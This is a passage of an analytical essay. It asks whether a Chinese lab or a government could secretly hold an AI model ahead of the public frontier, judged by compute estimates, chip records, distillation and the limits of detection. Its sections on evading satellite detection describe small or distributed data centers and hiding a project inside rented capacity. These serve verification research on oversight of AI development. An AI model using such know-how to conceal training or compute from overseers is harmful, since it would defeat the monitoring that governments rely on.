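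A head count gives all ten returnees equal weight, though one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures, but its models were only months behind.

### Taking a composite ranking apart

A composite ranking combines many such counts into a single score per country, usually by dividing each country's figure by the leader's, multiplying by a weight and adding up the results. The example below is made up, but it uses Stanford's figures.

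| Indicator | United States | China | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Papers in the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 100 | 89 |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 100 | 57 |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 41 | 100 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 16 | 100 |

With equal weights, China leads by 81 to 71. If notable models get 40%, the next two rows 20% each and the last two 10% each, the United States leads by 86 to 73. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. The result depends mostly on how much weight the last two rows get, which measure volume. If the first three rows are weighted equally, and so are the last two, China leads whenever the last two together get more than about 30%.

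Dividing by population changes the order again. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, compared with 7.0 for China and 4.7 for the United States. Switzerland has the most AI authors and inventors per head, though it isn't one of the seven places with a notable model in 2025 on Stanford's chart.

A composite ranking can't show who has the strongest model, however it is weighted, because it adds up everything a country does, while the frontier depends on the single best model. In 2025 Alibaba released 11 notable models and Anthropic seven, but according to Stanford the best model in March 2026 was Anthropic's. Many rankings also include inputs, which a country may not be able to use for AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that power can't replace missing chips.

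Rankings like this are even less useful for detecting hidden models. If a Chinese developer had secretly been three months ahead of every American one on September 1, 2026, every number in the table would be the same.

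## Using compute to limit what could be hidden

Training compute comes closer to ruling out a hidden model than papers, patents or head counts do, because training a model requires chips. If outsiders know roughly how many AI chips a country has, they can estimate the largest training run it could have kept secret.

### How many chips a training run takes

Four numbers determine training compute:

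training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run uses. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list at 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. At 40% utilization,

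chips = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 32,000

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so the whole run needs about 42 megawatts.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. At 20% utilization, the run takes 64,000 chips. The rated speed is for 16-bit numbers, and chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit might need only 16,000. A developer with fewer chips could also train for longer. About 8,000 H100s could finish the run in a year, but American models have been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so a slow run would use up much of the lead it was supposed to create.

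The 90-day run would need more chips if they were Chinese. According to Blablová and Rahman, DeepSeek found in its own tests that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. At that level, the run would need about 54,000 910Cs.

### What China has

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. On its page *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI tracks the site using satellite images and company statements, and estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the combined speed of 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 would then have about 1.2 million.

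Horinger could still do a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks if Huawei used the whole site for it at 40% utilization. Colossus 2 would take two and a half days.

The history of the Horinger site gives a firmer limit. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents from June 2025, 41,000 from May 2026 and 81,000 from mid-August. A training run there could have used at most about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by September 1, 2026, even if Huawei had put every chip on it from the day the first building opened.

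China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 11% of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects the site to triple by the third quarter of 2027.

Most national comparisons are ratios, and they vary a lot depending on what the analyst counts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in a 2026 report that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about 10 times as much as China does. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older analysis based on 2025 spending figures, used a ratio of five.

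The gap between the computing power China produces and what it can access is mostly American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that these chips will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of the sales are legal. The US government approved exports of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, although Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

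The scale of smuggling is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At the H100's original price of $44,000, that is about 3,600 chips, a ninth of the number in the worked example. Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers had probably brought in tens of thousands of high-end chips in 2024, which would be enough for the whole run.

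80,000 Hours describes renting abroad as the biggest channel. Such renting is legal under US rules as long as the chips stay outside China. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers. If each held the usual eight chips, 90 days of work at 40% utilization would come to about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

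Counting data centers in China isn't enough, because Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. IFP reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand. If that's right, a count of Chinese sites would have missed the chips used to train China's best model of the summer. Renting abroad has since become harder. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had allegedly delayed its releases for lack of chips.

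Domestic production won't soon change this. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

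### What DeepSeek's six million dollars paid for

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company whose chips outsiders couldn't count. In December 2024 it published a technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1 a few weeks later. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. The press then reported this figure as the cost of R1, and often as the cost of DeepSeek's whole effort, though DeepSeek had stated in the report that it left out earlier research and experiments.

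The published chip-hours are believable. They amount to 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, and an H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 40% utilization gives 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This check is weak because 40% is an assumption and Epoch AI probably relied on some of the same published details.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including slower versions for China, with servers costing around $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times the figure DeepSeek published. Both figures can be right, because SemiAnalysis counted everything the company could use, including the chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, while DeepSeek counted two months' rent for one successful run.

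Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. It still estimates R1's compute at about a tenth of that of OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is a guess.

A lab's chip stock matters much more than the cost of its published run in judging whether it has a hidden lead. DeepSeek could hardly have trained a secret model alongside its published one with only 2,048 chips, but it could have with 50,000. If all 50,000 had been as fast as H100s, a 90-day run could have reached 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 40 times R1's total. No such model has come to light. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out fifteen months after R1, and CAISI found it about eight months behind the leading American models.

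### Turning a compute ratio into months

IFP has also estimated the lead that the American compute advantage should give. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the top US labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the lead Epoch AI measures.

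A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so IFP's conversion allows 3.25 months for each:

lead in months = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(compute ratio)

This assumes that the leader's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods) grows about 13-fold a year. That is roughly the growth expected if, each year, raw compute quadruples and methods become three times as efficient. A ratio of 16 would correspond to 16 months if effective compute grew only eightfold a year, and to 11 months if it grew twentyfold.

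The table applies the same conversion to all the ratios. The last column ignores distillation.

| Source of the ratio | What it compares | US advantage | China's share of the two countries' total | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | All compute | 5 times | 17% | 7.5 months |
| IFP's 2026 report | Compute each country can use | 10 times | 9% | 11 months |
| IFP, as described by ChinaTalk | Top labs' compute | 16 times | 6% | 13 months |
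| IFP's 2026 report | Production of computing power | 50–100 times | 1–2% | 18–22 months |

Doubling the ratio adds only a little over three months to the estimated lead, so an analyst who is unsure whether the ratio is 10 or 16 is unsure of the lead by about two months.

IFP's own report is harder to reconcile with the estimate that ChinaTalk describes. It gives an advantage of 10 times and a current lead of about eight months, and adds that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven more. The lead without distillation would then be about 15 months, longer than the 13 months from a ratio of 16. The seven months come from a US industry estimate, and American companies have a reason to prefer a high number because they want the government to act against distillation.

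The conversion from compute to months fits the most famous example poorly. If R1 took a tenth of o1's compute, DeepSeek should have been about 11 months behind. Judged by release dates, it was one to four months behind. The error shrinks if we add the months OpenAI held o1-preview before releasing it. Reasoning models were also a new method that other labs could copy quickly once they knew it worked. This is one noisy data point, but it is a reason not to use the conversion for any single model.

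That leaves the 6.5 months for distillation, which is two doublings, or the equivalent of four times as many chips. Epoch AI similarly estimated in April 2026 that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. Both estimates draw partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so they are not fully independent. In those experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8% for R1, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9%. The savings also vary by subject, and Epoch AI found them far larger on a mathematics benchmark than on graduate-level science questions.

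Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers put the gap at three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates it could almost double without distillation. That would make distillation worth a little less than three to six months. Taking all of these estimates together, three to seven months seems a fair range.

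There may soon be better evidence. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth about six months and the defenses hold, Chinese models should slip further behind during 2027. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether the defenses were the cause, because the rental rules tightened at about the same time.

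### The denials

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. In September 2026, Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum from April that describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

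Only Anthropic can check its counts, and it is asking Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. The counts also measure how much text the firms collected, not how much their models improved. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but the internet contains many chatbot transcripts, so a model could learn to do this without distillation.

A lab could truthfully say that distillation isn't the main cause of its progress and still have done a lot of it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade the company's AI division to distill other companies' models. The ban suggests that people in the industry take the effect of distillation seriously. One reported reason for it was to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as giving another, that distillation can keep closing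 the gap but makes it difficult to truly surpass the model being copied.

### Why a withheld model is out of reach

Distillers need a model they can query, so they can at best approach the strongest one on sale and cannot distill an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Longer release delays in America therefore also slow Chinese labs. In ChinaTalk's example, US labs hold each model for an extra six months, and Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on those models, the public gap would stay about the same while the internal gap grew by six months.

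Compute limits count strongly against the opposite claim, that China is secretly ahead. A developer that has passed every American model has no stronger one left to distill. On IFP's figures, compute alone leaves Chinese labs 13 months behind, so a three-month lead would mean making up 16 months. That would take about 30 times as much effective compute as the figures allow them. This is a high estimate, because a secret project could first distill its way close to the public frontier and then make up only the remaining gap by itself.

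A limit based on compute doesn't cover theft, because someone who stole the weights of an unreleased American model would have its full abilities without training anything. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed actors can currently steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. But a thief would only match the company that made the model, and would need further training to get ahead.

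### If the methods improve instead

The strongest objection is that a country with few chips might have found much better ways to use them. By IFP's conversion, a Chinese model 10 to 15 months ahead of the best public Chinese one would need 8 to 25 times its effective compute. The formula limits only the part of effective compute that comes from chips. If the public model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations and its developer's methods stayed the same, the hidden one would need roughly 27,000 to 79,000 H100s for 90 days, which at the top end is nearly all of Horinger. If the methods were ten times better, it would need at most 8,000.

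The objection became much harder to dismiss on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

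*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair reading, and it matters because the largest models set the frontier. But some models that advanced the frontier were well below 10<sup>26</sup>. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days and draws about 4 megawatts, and Horinger could do 25 of those at once. Estimates of what it takes to train frontier models also now look unreliable, and any ceiling for a hidden model rests on them.

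Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. A model's capabilities can improve greatly while this loss barely changes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 19 months of progress at the recent pace.

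However, those gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which also needs many chips. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to it, up from a twentieth in early 2024. An unchanged pretraining loss shows that the methods improved, but also that the compute went elsewhere.

### Do labs with few chips find better methods?

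A Chinese lab could gain a secret lead through better methods only if it found them before the American labs did. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's April essay, thinks this is unlikely. Testing an idea often takes a lot of compute, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. AI labs, including small Chinese ones, spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined, so it could try many more ideas.

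Ho adds that some innovations, such as the transformer, bring bigger savings at larger scale, and that the labs with the most compute can pay for the best researchers. Junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, adjusted for prices. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models, which fits Ho's argument.

However, a shortage of chips also gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and AI Under Heaven says that Chinese labs lead the world in research on efficiency. The usual example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. A lab with small training runs can also try riskier designs, because it loses less when a run fails. Ho grants these points and says that big breakthroughs could still change the conclusions drawn from compute.

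The historical record is also less informative than it looks, because it contains only the methods that became public.

On balance I think Ho's argument holds up as a statement about averages but can't exclude a single lucky discovery.

A lucky discovery would also have to stay secret for most of a year from American labs that run ten times as many experiments and are looking for the same thing. Reasoning models didn't stay exclusive to OpenAI that long after o1-preview came out, and several companies had the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it.

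Automated research is likely to make a chip shortage a bigger disadvantage. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. But automated researchers need chips too. Even if a final training run is cheap, the lab with more compute can run more of these researchers, and better ones if it keeps its strongest model in-house.

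### How much one project could gather

The limit therefore applies better to a developer's total compute, including experiments, than to any one run. National ratios can mislead here because no American company has all of America's chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It argues that the amount in a single project is what counts, and that China could catch up or even take the lead by concentrating its chips better than the United States does.

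If the United States has three quarters of the world's AI compute and China has a tenth of that, China's share is 7.5%. A Chinese project using every chip in the country, and every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad, would have about as much compute as OpenAI on those older figures, and half as much as Google. It could plausibly match an American company if its methods were as good, but it would need better methods to get clearly ahead.

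A secret project would also have to take chips from companies that are using them. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, by 80,000 Hours' count. A project that took half of the country's compute would leave those services running, with difficulty, but would have only about a quarter as much compute as Google. By IFP's conversion, a fourfold compute disadvantage corresponds to a lag of six and a half months.

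## Judging whether a secret state project would be noticed

Taking half of a country's AI chips would be hard to do quietly, and a project that size would also need electricity, buildings and people. The traces these leave are important for judging claims about a government, because a secret state model has no release date or public test scores.

| What a state would need | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|
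| Tens of thousands of AI chips | Sales and shipping records, or companies that run short |
| Tens of megawatts of power | New substations and power lines, or fuel deliveries to a private plant |
| Buildings with heavy cooling | Construction work, cooling towers, waste heat |
| A few hundred skilled people | Departures from companies, and colleagues who notice |
| Test users | More people who know, and operations that go suspiciously well |

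A single training run can take far fewer chips than the first row suggests, but a developer that wants to stay ahead has to run experiments all year. DeepSeek was still behind with an estimated 50,000 chips, and that many H100s would draw about 65 megawatts.

### Why small sites are hard to find

Most of the careful work on finding hidden AI projects comes from research on how countries could check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how small a data center can get before each detection method stops working. They found that satellites work best, and that the main clue is cooling.

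A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters, but it gives off 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment. The last column of the table uses the same 40% utilization as the earlier compute estimates.

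| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-meter container | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

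Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts. Their estimate comes from a single image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. Four sites is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

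Small sites also have more lookalikes. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though the estimate probably misses some Chinese ones. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses are of a similar size. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Electricity records don't help much because a foreign government usually can't get them, the operator can generate its own power, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even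 underground, but only from nearby, so they can be used to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would find the seabed much harder to use for a secret data center than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Large training runs need frequent hands-on repair, which is harder to do underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The ships that lay power cables are also few and easy to track.

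A state could also run its project inside an existing, well-known data center. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, because rental deals are sometimes secret. I think this is the most plausible way to hide a large project. Satellites would show the building but not who was using it, so the remaining evidence would come from the people involved and the customers who lost computing time.

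### What distributed training changes

Developers normally put the chips for a large training run in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Distributed training reduces this traffic enough to spread a run over distant sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, below the limit for satellite detection.

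Splitting a project also gives searchers more chances to find part of it. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be 88%. At 2% per site, it would be 33%. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily reveal the whole project, since a single small data center looks harmless.

Distributed training is also unproven at the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that it breaks the link between large runs and large visible sites, though at a higher cost, and that chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would restore much of the visibility. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of 10<sup>25</sup>. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) left open whether distributed training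 could keep up with the frontier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

Rahman's scenario also allows the evader up to two years per training run, because it assumes that a treaty has slowed everyone else. In an open race, long runs become pointless because someone who starts later with better chips and methods finishes with a better model. Rahman puts the limit at about four and a half months at the current pace of progress. A secret project trying to get ahead would therefore need more chips at once than one evading a treaty, which would make it easier to notice.

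### Chip records and the 15% figure

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public search has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI was looking for the biggest sites that it could check against public sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also gives a figure of about 15%, based on 13 large American sites that hold about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report therefore probably dates from the start of the project and covers no Chinese sites. Epoch AI has since added some, including Horinger.

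How Epoch AI finds its sites matters more than the percentage. It starts from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media, its own earlier research and satellite images. This works well for sites that someone has already mentioned. Caswell's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* lists further clues for American towns, such as zoning agendas, property records and utility filings. But a project on a military base could avoid most of that paperwork, and foreigners have much less information to work with in China.

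Ownership records account for far more chips than the search for buildings does. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

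The ceiling on a secret project's size is too high to be much use by itself. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and satellites would be unlikely to miss a site that big. The records are too coarse to reveal smaller projects. A Chinese project with 50,000 chips would use less than 5% of the Chinese total of 1.1 million, which is uncertain because of smuggling and foreign rentals.

### People who might talk

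In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 people credited in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built the data centers and supplied the equipment, so the number who could reveal a secret project is larger.

The pool of suitable researchers is small. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier development. If the number is 10,000, a project with 300 researchers would take 3% of them, and a much larger share of one country's specialists. Their colleagues would notice if they all left. A missing researcher is weak evidence, for the same reasons as a missing paper, but several research leaders leaving top companies within a few months without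 taking new jobs would be worth investigating. A careful government could prevent even this by having them work on the project without leaving their companies.

Informants have the best chance of explaining what a building is for, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they mainly risked their jobs, whereas someone who exposed a secret state project would risk prison or worse. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a project, which leaves fewer potential informants.

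Intercepted communications can also miss a training run, because its heavy traffic stays on the data center's internal network and a careful operator can cut the site off from the internet. Agencies would then have to rely on what staff and suppliers say to one another, which they may or may not be able to intercept.

Early research is very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes many more chips, so a project would start to become noticeable at that stage.

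### What the feasibility ratings mean

Scher and Thiergart rate visual satellite images, thermal images, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. A high rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle to using a method, not that it would find a well-hidden project. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which also assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. In the same report, they argue that governments should track chips because they can't count on finding secret data centers.

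Baker and colleagues are more skeptical of satellite images, which they class as a supplement because a determined violator could get around them. They put more trust in methods such as security features built into chips and sensors attached to chips, but these need years of development.

Many of the proposed measures also need the suspected country's cooperation. Inspectors can't count chips, install cameras or interview staff in a data center they have no right to enter. Without a treaty, other countries have to rely on satellites, spies, intercepts and public information, so the papers' more hopeful conclusions about verification don't apply to a secret project today.

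### Governments see more than the public

Intelligence agencies can combine sharper images with intercepts, informants and trade records. They are also better than international inspectors at detecting secret projects. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks for secret nuclear weapons work, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Outsiders who can pay for data fall between the agencies and outsiders who can't. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells its satellite-based data on data centers to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

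An outsider's failure to find a project is therefore much weaker evidence that none exists than an agency's failure. If a volunteer studies satellite images for a month and finds no secret Chinese data center, there is probably no huge, undisguised one in the places they searched. If an agency searched for years with informants inside several Chinese companies and found nothing, that would also be evidence against smaller and better-hidden sites.

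Agencies rarely publish their failures, so the public has to guess what they know from what governments do. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and made it harder for them to rent chips abroad. These are measures against a country that is behind, which suggests that the officials hadn't seen a Chinese project in the lead. This is modest evidence, since a government that knew of one might have reasons to keep quiet.

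### Is the US military years ahead of the companies?

Many people believe that public technology is years behind what the upper levels of the military have. *Anthropic, Hegseth, and the Strange Politics of Control*, in the newsletter The AI Philosopher, cites several military officers who told the newsletter's author this. One veteran's example was high-definition video, which he said the military was already using in the 1980s. He may be right, but the technology wasn't secret. Japan's public broadcaster demonstrated it in the United States in 1981, but it was too expensive for most homes.

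Companies have most of the chips and skilled people in AI. Epoch AI's ownership records cover more than three quarters of the world's frontier chips, and nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model did so at a company. A government project years ahead of all these companies would have needed a comparable supply of chips and skilled people.

The government's own behavior is better evidence. In July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software, then within a month told them to disregard the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems, had argued that losing Anthropic's Mythos model would make it far harder to find and fix flaws in the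 Pentagon's systems. Officials were also testing how well Mythos could break into protected foreign networks.

If the NSA were two years ahead, it would already have had the kind of model that companies will sell in 2028, and it would hardly have needed Mythos. I doubt that the officials who defended Mythos would have been unaware of a better model, even though secret programs keep information in compartments. Finding software flaws is one of the NSA's main jobs, and its senior officials would be among the first users of any government model that was much better at it.

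Other evidence is consistent with this but proves less. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing companies' models. The NSA might want access to all of them even if it had a better one, to know what everyone else could do. MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms* describes agreements to put seven companies' technology on classified networks. It also describes an internal AI platform that more than 1.3 million staff have used, but a secret model would not be put on a platform with that many users.

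Records from a lawsuit are more revealing because the Pentagon didn't choose to publish them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses them to describe how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If the military had a leading model of its own, it could have made that change itself.

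The government may still be some months ahead of the public, because it can get a company's model early or without the usual safeguards, but that kind of lead can't exceed what the company has.

Narrow classified systems are much more plausible than a secret general model. Agencies have data that no company has, such as intercepts and surveillance images, and tasks that no company works on. But large language models seem to be a recent addition even to classified work. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that these models had until then been able to read classified material but not train on it, and that earlier training contracts covered older computer-vision models and commercially available data. The Pentagon planned to have companies train military versions of their own models in secure data centers. A commercial model adapted this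 way might beat every public model at reading battlefield reports.

A narrow system can also be small enough to hide easily. If the claim is that the United States is secretly ahead at analyzing radar images, neither the chip records nor the dispute over Mythos is strong evidence against it.

### China's army

The Chinese version of the claim has less evidence on either side. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing could hide a data center for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The author concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that the Communist Party would hide any that existed. The same could be said of any building in China. A better version of the claim would include signs that should be visible if it were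 true, such as a large power supply or cooling plant at the site.

Foreigners know about the complex partly because satellites photographed its construction. So China couldn't hide the digging even at one of its most sensitive sites, though the pictures don't show what is being put inside.

As in the United States, what little is known about the army's AI, such as its use of a small Meta model for ChatBIT, counts against a secret project. So does China's shortage of chips. If the state had a large secret stock, it would have been letting its best companies fly training data to Malaysia in suitcases while it used its own chips for something else. A government could decide to do that, but it would slow down the companies whose models and staff a secret project would need.

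A lack of evidence is a weaker reason to rule out a secret project in China, though. No journalist can sue the Chinese army for its contracts, and employees of Chinese AI companies rarely speak to foreign reporters about secret work. If the NSA had a model years ahead of Anthropic's, some sign of it would probably have reached the press by now. A Chinese project could more easily stay out of the news, so ruling one out depends more on evidence about chips and on what foreign agencies can see. A narrow Chinese military system, trained on the army's own data with a few hundred chips, would probably go undetected by either method.

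## Checking the claim against past secrets and false alarms

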